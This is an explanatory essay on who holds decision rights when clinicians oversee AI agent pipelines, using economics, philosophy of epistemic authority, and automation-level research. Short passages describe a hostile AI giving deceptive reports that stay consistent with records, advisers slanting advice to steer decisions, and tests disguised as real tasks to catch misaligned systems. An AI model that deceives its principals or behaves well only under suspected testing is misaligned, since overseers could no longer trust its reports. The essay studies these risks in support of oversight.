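# Who decides when people and AI reason together: human oversight and the division of decision rights

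## What does it mean to hold authority when people and AI reason together?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of keeping people in a position to direct, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. For decades it mostly concerned one machine and one operator, such as an autopilot and a pilot, or a chemical plant and the person in its control room. It now also covers groups of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps and use other software to do it. These agents gather evidence, weigh options, draft plans and check one another's work, and a person approves the outcome, corrects it or sets the aim. A pipeline is a sequence of reasoning steps that several agents carry out, with or without people among them. Oversight of a pipeline raises the question of which party actually makes a decision when several contribute to it. Economists, engineers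 and librarians were asking that question long before anyone built a pipeline.

A hypothetical hospital uses a pipeline of AI agents to plan treatment for patients with advanced cancer. A records agent reads the patient's notes, scans and test results. A prognosis agent estimates how long she is likely to live under each available treatment, and in what condition. A planning agent drafts a treatment plan. A program called the orchestrator divides the work among these agents and combines their results into one document, which a clinician reads and signs. One patient has two serious options. With aggressive chemotherapy she would live about fourteen months, much of that time in hospital or ill from the drugs. With care aimed at comfort she would live about eight months, mostly at home. The plan recommends chemotherapy.

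Once the clinician signs, the pharmacy prepares the drugs and the ward finds a bed. He holds a decision right, which is a recognised entitlement to settle a question in a way that others must act on. His covers whether the hospital may offer this treatment. The patient also holds a decision right, since she chooses between fourteen hard months and eight easier ones. She is also the principal, the person on whose behalf everyone and everything else in the case is working.

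### Formal and real authority

Someone with the right to decide may have little control over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right formal authority and the effective control real authority. Formal authority may come from ownership, a contract, a company charter, custom or law. The clinician has it because the hospital's rules require his signature. Often someone else has real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

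Aghion and Tirole traced the gap to differences in what people know. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face at least three possible projects, which look alike until somebody investigates. At least one would do serious harm, so a superior who has learned nothing will not pick one at random. The subordinate investigates and recommends the project he likes best. If the superior has done her own investigation, she picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends. If she has learned nothing, she can only accept his proposal or do nothing, and she accepts because his favourite is on average good for her too. In that case he makes the decision, even though she could have overruled him.

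The algebra is short. Let B be the value to the superior of her best project, E the probability that she becomes informed, e the probability that the subordinate does, and α the fraction of B that she can expect when his favourite goes ahead. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost to her of finding out for herself. The middle term covers the cases in which he has real authority and she has only the formal kind. Now put the clinician in her place and the pipeline in the subordinate's, again with invented numbers. Suppose the clinician works through the evidence himself in one case out of ten, and the pipeline reaches a usable finding in nineteen out of twenty. The pipeline then settles 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, of all cases. If α is 0.8, the clinician's policy of approving what he has not checked yields 0.784B before the cost of his effort, against 0.1B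 if he refused every such plan. Given how little he knows, rubber-stamping is the sensible thing for him to do, and telling him to take his signature more seriously will not change the sum.

α corresponds to value alignment, or how closely the aims guiding an AI's choices match those of its principal. Aghion and Tirole had human subordinates in mind, whose aims diverge because of perks, career prospects or the effort a project demands. Software has no career, but its training or instructions can still favour survival over comfort. The model also assumes that α is above zero. This assumption matters because approving the pipeline's proposals unread would no longer make sense if they did harm on average.

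Real authority shifts towards the subordinate when the superior has too many decisions to look into, or too little time for any of them. It also shifts when the superior gets involved late. Company directors who wait for the annual report to get involved usually have to accept it, as Aghion and Tirole remarked, and so do outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the thesis. A clinician who first sees the case when the finished document appears on his screen is in much the same position.

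### Cognitive authority

In *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983), the librarian and philosopher Patrick Wilson examines how people decide whom to believe on matters they cannot check. He defines cognitive authority as "influence on one's thoughts that one would consciously recognize as proper" (quoted in Blechinger, 2023, *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset*). Nobody can acquire it by appointment, and a person has it only if someone believes them. It varies in degree and is limited to particular subjects, so an oncologist may have great authority on chemotherapy and none on grief. It also differs from expertise, since an expert whom nobody recognises is still an expert but has no cognitive authority. Rieh (2010), in *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information*, contrasts it with administrative authority, noting that the world's leading authority on a subject cannot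 give anyone an order.

Wilson listed several grounds on which people grant authority: occupation, formal education, reputation, striking results, the plausibility of what someone says, and personal trust. A prognosis agent has no medical degree, but it can qualify on other grounds. A record of accurate forecasts counts as striking results. A fluent, well-organised document is plausible whether or not it is right. Reputation can pass from one source to another, because people tend to believe those whom their authorities believe. If the patient trusts the clinician and the clinician trusts the prognosis agent, the patient comes to believe the agent's estimate of fourteen months, perhaps without knowing where it came from.

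So the clinician can keep his decision right and the formal authority behind it, because his name is on the plan and he could refuse to sign, but lose other kinds of authority. Real authority has passed to the pipeline if he has no independent view of the case. Cognitive authority has passed to it if he and the patient both defer to its estimates. Either loss can happen without the other. A clinician who distrusts the pipeline but has forty plans to sign before noon gives up real authority without granting the software cognitive authority. Another might rely on its survival estimates but draw up a different plan with the patient, treating it as an authority on prognosis while still making the decision himself.

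Wilson thought that at the highest degree of cognitive authority, believers let the source determine what it is an authority about. Blechinger applies this to the anonymous source behind the QAnon conspiracy movement, whose followers believe it on any subject. A pipeline can come close to this when the orchestrator determines which questions reach a person. If it handles the choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one as a medical question with a medical answer, the patient may never learn that she had a choice.

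The March 2026 Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes "cognitive surrender", in which a person gives up control of a question and adopts the AI's judgment as their own. Two academics at the Wharton business school had coined the phrase the month before. Cognitive surrender goes further than what Wilson described, since a person can treat a source as an authority and keep thinking. *The Architect of Knowledge* (Anker, 2026) assigns cognitive authority to whoever directs the production of knowledge with intention, control and judgment. By that standard, the clinician could keep it by directing the inquiry well, even if software did most of the work. This is a useful account of authorship, but Wilson's concept concerns who convinces others, and a person can direct an inquiry superbly without convincing anyone.

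### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Engineers and regulators use several phrases to describe a person's role in relation to an automatic system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) defines a human in the loop as one who takes an active part in the AI's operating cycle, and a human on the loop as one who supervises and intervenes only when necessary. A human in command determines at a high level how the AI functions. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without direct human input or intervention. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* names the first three approaches as ways to ensure proper oversight, and legislators have since written oversight duties into law.

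The clinician is in the loop because nothing happens until he signs. His signature is an approval gate, a point at which a pipeline waits for a person's decision. He would be on the loop if the pipeline ordered the drugs by itself while he watched a screen with a stop button. The patient probably never meets the people in command. A medical director or a hospital committee chose to use the pipeline and decided which diagnoses it handles and whether the prognosis agent reports only months of survival or also days at home.

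All these phrases describe a formal position, but not how much real authority comes with it. The clinician who checks one plan in ten counts as being in the loop just as much as a colleague who checks them all. The committee, which never sees a patient's file, may have more influence over the treatment than either of them. Jobs on the loop have a similar weakness. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) reported that automation was creating more and more posts whose holders had very high levels of responsibility and "very little to do".

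### Dividing the work

Engineers had usually started with the tasks and asked who should perform each one. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked this for the American board planning the future of air traffic control. They outlined four arrangements: full automation; automation with people monitoring it; semi-automatic control, with people performing certain critical functions; and control by people, with machines analysing and displaying the data. Later descriptions of people as "in the loop" or "on the loop" add little to this range.

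Their report is better known for its list of eleven comparisons, which *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces. The 1951 group thought people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at quick, forceful and precise responses, repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. The group added that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. A records agent now stores and recalls more than any physician could. Judgment is the hardest item to remove from the human list, partly because the word covers both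 estimating something correctly and deciding what is worth having.

Critics have attacked the list for sixty years. Some of them, as de Winter and Dodou recount, reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths, because handing a task to a computer gives the people around it new strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated ones. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made a related point about operators whom designers leave in charge of the abnormal cases. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of which functions people automate, namely those that machines perform better, and deny that it is meant to guide engineers. On that reading, the list predicts quite well that prognosis will go to software, but it does not address who is entitled to choose between the fourteen months and the eight.

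The list also treats each function as belonging to one side or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a scale with ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
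| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it sees fit |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The hospital's pipeline is at level 5. For the patient, the step from level 3 to level 4 may matter more than the step from 5 to 6, where silence begins to count as consent, though arguments about oversight tend to focus on the latter. At level 3 the clinician sees chemotherapy and comfort care side by side and has a reason to ask her which she prefers, but at level 4 he sees only the plan the system has selected.

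A single number can't show that a system automates some parts of a decision heavily and others hardly at all, as it may. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

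In the hospital, the records agent acquires the information. If it leaves out a nurse's note that the patient dreads dying on a ward, because it classes the note as clinically irrelevant, no later stage can take that into account. The prognosis agent does the analysis, and if it reports only months of survival, fourteen will look better than eight. The planning agent and the orchestrator handle selection by drafting one plan and presenting it. Action begins when the ordering system books the bed and the drugs. The clinician signs between selection and action, so he can veto the plan, but acquisition and analysis run near the top of the scale and nobody checks what they leave out. A hospital could keep the same software and divide the work differently, for instance by letting the agents collect and estimate as before but requiring them to present both options without a recommendation.

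### What makes a choice value-sensitive

A choice is value-sensitive when it depends on what matters and to whom, so fully informed people could still disagree about it. One way to test for this is to imagine that everyone knows and agrees on every relevant fact, and then see whether any disagreement remains. If two oncologists disagree about whether chemotherapy would give a patient fourteen months or ten, their dispute is factual, and better evidence could in principle settle it. But two patients with the same disease and the same reliable forecast may choose differently without either being mistaken, because one wants to see a grandchild born and the other wants to be at home.

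A choice can be difficult or high-stakes without being value-sensitive. Working out whether two of her drugs interact may be very hard and still involve no question of what matters. A wrong dose can kill, yet nobody who knew all the facts and wanted the patient to live would defend it. Her own choice could be easy for her and still be value-sensitive. Many real decisions mix factual questions with questions of value, as the draft plan does when it combines a forecast of survival with an unstated view about how much survival is worth.

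Arguments over whether the person or the AI should hold a decision right mostly appeal to three criteria. Expertise concerns which of them is more likely to get the answer right. Severity concerns how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. Value alignment concerns how closely the aims guiding the AI's choices match those of the people it serves. All three apply in the hospital case. The pipeline may well forecast survival better than the clinician can. A mistake could shorten the patient's life by months or fill her last months with treatment she did not want. The planning agent may also prioritize length of life over comfort when she would not.

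## When is it rational to hand a decision to an AI whose values differ from yours?

People often leave decisions to others whose aims differ somewhat from their own. An investor follows an adviser whose fees she would rather not pay, and a patient relies on a doctor who gives her case less time than she would like. Both may be right to do so, because the adviser and the doctor know things they don't. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) start from examples like these and ask when an AI's values are close enough to a person's that she does better by letting it decide.

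In their framework, the principal weighs the agent's value alignment, its accuracy (how close its beliefs come to the truth), and its reach (the range of actions and problems open to it). Unlike Aghion and Tirole's superior, who knew how far her subordinate's aims diverged from her own, this principal is unsure about all three and has to act on her best guesses.

### Trusting an agent with every decision

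Suppose first that principal and agent want exactly the same things and differ only in what they believe. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out what it would take for her to hand over any decision whatever, which they liken to giving someone power of attorney. A decision problem is a set of options, each with a payoff in every possible state of the world. The agent picks the option with the highest expected payoff according to its own probabilities. In their terminology the principal "values" the agent if, for every decision problem and every option O in it,

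Eπ(S) ≥ Eπ(O)

where Eπ is the average she expects given her own beliefs, and S is whatever the agent would choose. She does not need to know in advance what that will be.

They proved that she values the agent if and only if she totally trusts it. Total trust is a condition on beliefs alone. For every uncertain quantity X and every threshold t,

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

where E(X) is the agent's estimate of X. In words: if all she learns is that the agent's estimate is at least t, her own estimate should be at least t as well.

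An example in which trust fails shows why the two conditions go together. Suppose patients care only about how long they live, and let X be survival under chemotherapy. Suppose also that when the prognosis agent forecasts twelve months or more, the clinician has good reason to expect only ten. If a second treatment reliably gives just under twelve, the agent will pick chemotherapy in the very cases where it overestimates, and those patients will lose almost two months on average. Whenever an agent overestimates a quantity in this way, there is some decision that the principal should keep for herself. Dorst and colleagues also proved the converse, that whenever the principal should expect to do worse by delegating a decision, there is some quantity that the agent overestimates.

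The principal can have total trust in the agent without adopting its opinions. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, she thinks two states of the world equally likely. The agent will be 80 per cent confident of the first state if the first is true, and 90 per cent confident of the second if the second is true. If she learned that the agent was 80 per cent confident of the first state, she would be certain of it, so the agent is too cautious. But on a bet that wins 1 for naming the right state and loses 1 for naming the wrong one, the agent always wins, while her expected gain from guessing is zero. If the agent instead put 80 per cent on whichever state was false, it would always lose the bet, however well informed it looked.

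The condition is still strict, because it covers every quantity. Most trust is local. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Total trust can also be limited to a single question, so a prognosis agent might deserve it on survival but not on how well a patient would sleep at home.

### When values differ as well

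Herrmann and colleagues then gave the agent a utility function of its own, V, alongside the principal's u. Let K stand for the fact that the agent has some particular set of beliefs and values. They proved that the principal values the agent if and only if, for every such K and every pair of actions a and b,

if Eπ(u(a) | K) > Eπ(u(b) | K), then E(V(a)) > E(V(b)).

So whenever she would prefer a to b if she knew exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must also prefer a to b. They call this near-perfect alignment. The agent's utilities can still be on a different scale from hers.

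A single disagreement is enough to violate the condition. Suppose a planning agent makes the same choices its patients would, except that for very frail patients it picks a longer life where they would pick comfort. One can then construct a decision between two options that differ only in their results for the frail. The agent chooses badly for them, and its good judgment about other patients cannot compensate, because both options give those patients the same results. The proof assumes that the set of possible actions is rich enough for such decisions to exist and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values.

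Much of the theorem's force therefore comes from the word "every". No hospital proposes to hand over every conceivable decision, and nobody would expect a human colleague to choose better in all of them. The theorem is a good argument against giving an AI general authority to make decisions, but it has little bearing on whether the same AI should schedule scans.

With a narrower range of decisions, the principal can disagree with the agent and still do best by delegating. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it does not. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. She knows the agent will estimate it at either 60 or 40 per cent, but she thinks the agent is so underconfident that rain is certain if it says 60 and impossible if it says 40. If x is 0.5, she expects to gain nothing by deciding alone and 0.25 by delegating. For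 any x, she expects to do at least as well by delegating as by deciding alone. Yet if x is 0.9 and the agent's estimate is 60 per cent, the agent would refuse the bet, while she would take it if she knew that estimate.

### A box worth −5, 3 or 8

Herrmann and colleagues also worked through an example in which the agent, unlike the previous one, does not share the values of the principal, Alice. She can open a box or leave it shut. The box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and leaving it shut is worth 0. Opening it is worth (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it.

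Bob, the agent, first looks into a different box and learns one value that Alice's box does not contain. If his payoffs were the same as hers, he would open her box only if the two remaining values had a positive average. He would open it after ruling out −5 (average 5.5) or 3 (average 1.5), but not 8 (average −1). However, Bob's payoff from opening it is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's, and she does not know which. Her payoffs in the six equally likely cases are as follows.

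| Contents of the box | Value Bob rules out | Bob shares her values | Bob's payoff is 4 higher | Bob's payoff is 3 lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 3 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

Alice would do better to delegate to a Bob who shared her values than to decide alone. The Bob who gains 4 opens the box whatever he has seen, so Alice gets 2.00, the same as she would get alone. The Bob who loses 3 opens it only when he knows that −5 is impossible, so he leaves too many good boxes closed and Alice gets 1.83. Since Alice may get either Bob, delegating brings her an average of 1.92, which is less than she would get alone, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reached the same conclusion using their own score instead of expected payoff.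 They print a total of 32/12 for Bob's gains, although the entries in their table add up to 43/12, but the conclusion holds with either figure.

The margin is small because a shift in Bob's payoff hurts Alice only if it changes what he does. Any shift between −1.5 and +1 leaves all his choices the same, so she still gets the full 2.33. If she believes his shift is either in that range or −3, she should delegate when she puts the chance of it being in that range above one third.

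### Reach

An AI agent may also face different problems from the ones its principal would have faced. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can open three boxes and he can open five. Hers are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the last one shut, so a box drawn at random from the three is worth 0.67 to her on average. Bob's two extra boxes are worth 2.5 and 5, which raises the average to 1.90. Alice gains by delegating even though Bob's judgment is no better than hers, and she would still gain if he kept up to 1.23 for himself.

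Reach can just as easily make things worse. Suppose Bob could also open a sixth box whose payoff to Alice is always −10, and that he would open it for his own reasons. The average over six boxes falls to −0.08, so she should go back to her three. Herrmann and colleagues mention manipulation techniques and high-stakes automated negotiations as options a capable AI might bring within reach. A pipeline that can search every open clinical trial may find an option that no clinician at the hospital had heard of. But if it can also enrol patients in those trials, it could expose them to mistakes that a pipeline limited to drafting plans could not make. The hospital can't easily inspect the pipeline's values, but it can decide which systems the pipeline may write to.

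The principal therefore has to compare two distributions of problems: μ(self), the ones she would meet, and μ(delegate), the ones the agent would meet. Herrmann and colleagues would have her delegate when

S(agent's choices, μ(delegate)) ≤ S(her own choices, μ(self))

where S is losses minus gains, so that lower is better. Losses include both bad gambles taken and good gambles refused. This has an awkward consequence, because a good gamble refused adds to the losses and is also missing from the gains, and so counts twice. Comparing expected payoffs under the two distributions avoids the problem.

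In one example, a box is equally likely to hold −400, 25, 100 or 225. Alice would leave it shut, since opening it would bring her −12.5 on average. Bob can rule out one wrong value before deciding, but he weighs each sum by its square root, with a minus sign for losses. Letting him decide would bring Alice 22.9 on average, compared with 29.2 for an agent who shared her values. She should therefore delegate to Bob only if it costs her less than 22.9. If he charges 50, she loses about 27 on average, but Herrmann and colleagues' score still favours hiring him.

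### What the principal has to know

These calculations assume that both parties maximise expected utility, with stable preferences and coherent probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues concede that AI systems built on neural networks may not fit this assumption, since their preferences can shift with context or even be cyclic. They reply that if universal delegation is this hard to justify with a transparent and rational agent, it can only be harder with an opaque one. This is a fair defence of the negative theorem, but it gives less support to their claim that limited delegation can be worthwhile despite misalignment, because a gain calculated for a consistent Bob may vanish if his choices depend on how a question is worded. Alice needs to predict Bob's behaviour, and his having coherent values helps her mainly by making that easier.

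She also needs probabilities for those values. In the box example, she knows that the shift is +4 or −3 with even odds, but probably no one knows that much about any real AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) holds that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but predicts that this will change in economies where agents act for many different users and for one another, and where those who deal with them don't know their objectives.

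Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, studied a principal who knows only that an AI may be friendly or hostile and who weighs the best case against the worst. In their example, a risky treatment benefits 40 per cent of patients. Treating one of them is worth 1, and treating anyone else is worth −1. Without further information, the principal does best by treating nobody, for a payoff of 0. The principal then gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks what share of each group would benefit. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, the AI reports this, and the payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the smaller group again contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that nobody in it would benefit and that two thirds of the larger group would. This lie is consistent with the hospital's records,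 because two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent. The principal therefore treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, for a payoff of −0.6.

One remedy is to limit the share of patients whose treatment the AI can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI can single out only 1 per cent of all patients, a hostile AI can cause at most 1 per cent to be mistreated. In this case, widening the AI's influence improves the best outcome exactly as fast as it worsens the worst, so a principal who worries more about the worst should give it no information. This approach requires far less knowledge of the AI than listing its possible utility functions. It is also more pessimistic, because it compares a flawless adviser with a malicious one that knows everything and leaves out the moderately biased adviser in between.

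The principal could try delegating and learn from the results. Herrmann and colleagues treat repeated delegation as a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns by experience which of several slot machines pays best. In their preliminary simulations, a standard algorithm settled on the right choice, provided that the payoffs did not vary too much. They add that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. It quickly becomes impractical in the box's example, where payoffs vary so widely that Alice would need roughly 26,000 tries under each arrangement to distinguish a difference of 0.08 from chance at the usual 95 per cent level. In the hospital, each try is a decision about a patient's treatment, and a patient who has spent her last months on chemotherapy can't report how the months at home would have compared.

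Testing the AI in advance would spare patients from harm. Fudenberg and Liang describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues to mix real tasks with tests that the AI cannot distinguish from them. A misaligned system would then either misbehave during a test or behave well throughout because any task might be a test. The scheme requires many tests and an AI that remembers them imperfectly.

### Handing over or asking for advice

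Alice can also ask Bob what he thinks and then decide for herself. But Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask for its advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her own uncertainty.

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through the standard case. In a hospital version, the ideal dose of a drug lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the clinician considers every dose equally likely to be the right one. An adviser knows the ideal dose but favours one that is higher by b. The clinician's loss is the square of the distance between the dose given and the ideal. If he delegates, the adviser overshoots by b every time and the loss is b². If he asks for advice instead, the adviser has a reason to exaggerate and the clinician has a reason to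 discount the advice, so only coarse messages are believable.

With b at 0.1, the adviser can credibly convey only whether the ideal dose is below or above 0.3. The clinician then gives the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65, and his average loss is 0.031. His average loss would be 0.083 if he ignored the adviser and always gave 0.5, and 0.010 if he delegated the choice. The best arrangement in this case is to delegate with a limit, letting the adviser choose any dose up to 0.9, which lowers the average loss to about 0.0087.

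The clinician here knows which way the adviser leans, but Ottaviani found that the ranking reverses when he does not. If the adviser is equally likely to favour too much or too little, by the same amount, asking achieves the 0.0087 and beats simple delegation. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, likewise found that uncertainty about an expert's bias can make it better to keep control and ask. For a yes-or-no decision, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, showed that asking and delegating give the same result when the bias is small and the principal has no information of her own. Asking is better if she has some information, or if the bias is so large that she should ignore the advice.

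Suppose that Bob only recommends whether Alice should open the box, and she does not know which way he leans. He advises against opening in four of the twelve equally likely combinations of contents, clue and shift. In those four, the box holds −5, −5, 3 and 8, an average of 0.25, so she should open it anyway. Asking him therefore gets her 2.00, which is better than the 1.92 from delegating but no better than if he had never looked. If he showed her the value he had seen, she could make the aligned choice each time and get 2.33.

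Dessein's result assumes that the adviser slants its reports to get the decision it wants, which some AI systems may do and others may not. For example, a planning agent that overvalues survival could use sound forecasts from a separate prognosis agent. A clinician with access to those forecasts would lose nothing by making the decision himself. When people choose between taking an AI's advice and delegating to it, whether it reports honestly can matter more than whether it shares their values.

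Keeping the final decision protects a principal only if she weighs the advice she receives. If she follows every recommendation, she has in effect delegated, and Ottaviani showed that she can end up worse off than if she had delegated openly. When half of an adviser's clients correct for its bias and half take its advice at face value, it exaggerates to all of them by twice its bias. With a bias of b = 0.1, the trusting half lose 0.04 each, four times what they would lose by delegating openly.

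An approval gate gives the clinician a veto, which is a weaker power than making the decision after hearing advice. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Garfagnini and colleagues, however, cite later work in which a veto helps, for instance when the principal carefully chooses what happens after a refusal. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this literature to AI decision support, where a manager who has final sign-off can still lose real authority to the system that proposes the options.

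## Should whoever knows more make the decision?

Alice could use Bob's advice because she knew what each of his answers implied about the box. A clinician who reads a forecast from a prognosis agent rarely knows that much. He has his own opinion about how long the patient will live, and he knows that the agent's forecasts have been more accurate than his over the past year. Keeping the decision right doesn't settle what he should do with his opinion when the forecast contradicts it, and philosophers disagree about this question.

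### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought of authority as a service. He held that someone has legitimate authority over a person if that person would do better at what he already has reason to do by following the authority's directives than by working it out alone. The directive then replaces the person's own reasons, which is why Raz called it a pre-emptive reason. McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014) recounts how Raz extended the idea to expert advice and how Linda Zagzebski built a theory of belief on it. On her view, called pre-emptionism, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". On the rival total-evidence view, the expert's word is evidence, perhaps very weighty, which people should combine with everything else they know.

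The main support for pre-emptionism is the track-record argument. Suppose that on one kind of yes-or-no question an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a clinician 75 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 30 cases out of 100, and the AI will be right in 22.5 of those. If the clinician always defers to the AI, he will be right 90 per cent of the time. If he keeps his own answer in a random third of the disagreements, he will be right 85 per cent of the time. Raz concluded that someone who gives his own view any independent weight ends up between his record and the authority's, and that he can match the authority only by letting its judgment replace his.

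If the clinician can tell when he is likely to be right in a disagreement with the AI, he gains by keeping to his own judgment in those cases, provided that he is right in more than half of them. Defenders of pre-emption reply that he would then be the better source for those cases, so the AI was never an authority on them. This is fair, but it makes the principle harder to apply, because the clinician needs to know who is better on the case in front of him, and he can't learn that from a good overall record.

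Critics also ask what happens when an authority says something absurd. In a much-discussed example, a doctor whose advice has always been excellent tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. A patient who had set aside her own reasons would seem to have no grounds to object. Zagzebski answers that the patient may be surer that 4,000 pills are too many than that the doctor is a reliable guide to her health, so she can stop treating him as an authority. *Preemptive Authority* does not go as far. It denies that outrageousness alone is a reason to reject an expert's judgment, because some outrageous judgments are true.

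The two views often lead to nearly the same result. Suppose the clinician puts the chance that a treatment will shrink a tumour at 30 per cent and the AI puts it at 80. If he is 95 per cent sure that the AI is the better judge, he might weight the two estimates by that confidence and get 77.5 per cent. If he is only 50 per cent sure, he gets 55. The choice between the two views therefore matters little for a source with a long and relevant record, but a great deal for a newly installed system that nobody has checked against outcomes.

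Neither view shows that the better source has a right to decide. As Rieh noted, being the leading authority on a subject does not entitle anyone to give orders. An AI's track record can give the clinician an excellent reason to believe its forecast, but that alone does not oblige him to follow its treatment plan.

### Four reasons not to defer

Lange (2025) brought this debate to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He argues that some systems already qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because, whether or not they have beliefs, they are much better placed than their users to get certain questions right. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, also argue that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority, and that it may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

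Lange nevertheless rejects pre-emptionism about AI. Users who have seen a system succeed may wrongly assume that its output already reflects whatever they know. They may also miss signs of trouble that they would catch in a person, such as hesitation or incoherence. And a doctor who replaces his own reasoning with an unexplained verdict has no reasons left for his decision. This last worry applies more to an image classifier than to a language model, which will give reasons on request, though they may not be the ones that produced the answer.

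His alternative is a default of deference with exceptions. A user should withhold or revisit deference if any of these holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

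Otherwise the user defers.

A pre-emptionist could accept most of this list, because the track-record argument doesn't support deference when an AI is outside its validated domain and has no record there, when recurring errors have damaged its record, or when a comparable authority with an equally good record disagrees. The exception for new evidence is different because it lets the user's own reasons count against a source that is still more reliable than he is.

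Lange is right about this exception. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such situations "broken leg" cases. A formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema may be right nearly every week, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning can make a better prediction. In the hospital, a patient might tell the clinician that she stopped taking her tablets a week ago. If nobody has entered this in her notes, the prognosis agent has worse information now than it had when it built its good record.

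Usually, though, the clinician does best to add the fact to the notes and rerun the forecast, as Lange also suggests. If he then accepts the revised figure, he is still deferring. If he adjusts the forecast in his head instead, he may misjudge how much the tablets matter. He may also count their effect twice, because the agent could already have inferred from the patient's blood tests that she had stopped taking them.

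So the four conditions mostly limit where the track-record argument applies, and within those limits it still holds. When no exception applies, Lange's user does what a pre-emptionist would do, even though Lange defines his view as one on which the AI's output joins the user's reasons and never replaces them. His account adds that the user must stay competent enough to notice when an exception applies. Lange regards this requirement as a case for human oversight that does not depend on accountability or autonomy, and as some protection against the loss of expertise.

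The job is open to abuse, however. When a system is opaque, it is nearly always plausible that the AI left something out, so a clinician who dislikes a forecast can usually find a reason to set it aside. Experiments can test whether people set forecasts aside in the right cases.

### When clinicians overrule an AI

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turned the question into one that researchers can answer by counting. Suppose a person and an AI each give an answer, and the final decision follows their shared answer whenever they agree. The team can then do better than the AI only when the person overrules it, so its gain over the AI is the share of cases in which the person rightly overrules it minus the share in which the person wrongly does so. The team therefore beats the AI if and only if more than half of the overrides are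 right. By the same reasoning, it beats the person alone if and only if the person was wrong in more than half of the cases where they accepted the AI's answer over their own.

Researchers call it synergy when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Augmentation is a lower standard that requires only doing better than the person alone. Campagner and colleagues looked for synergy in seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The last column below is calculated from their published counts.

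| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Overrides that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee lesions (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Bowel inflammation (capsule endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
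| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

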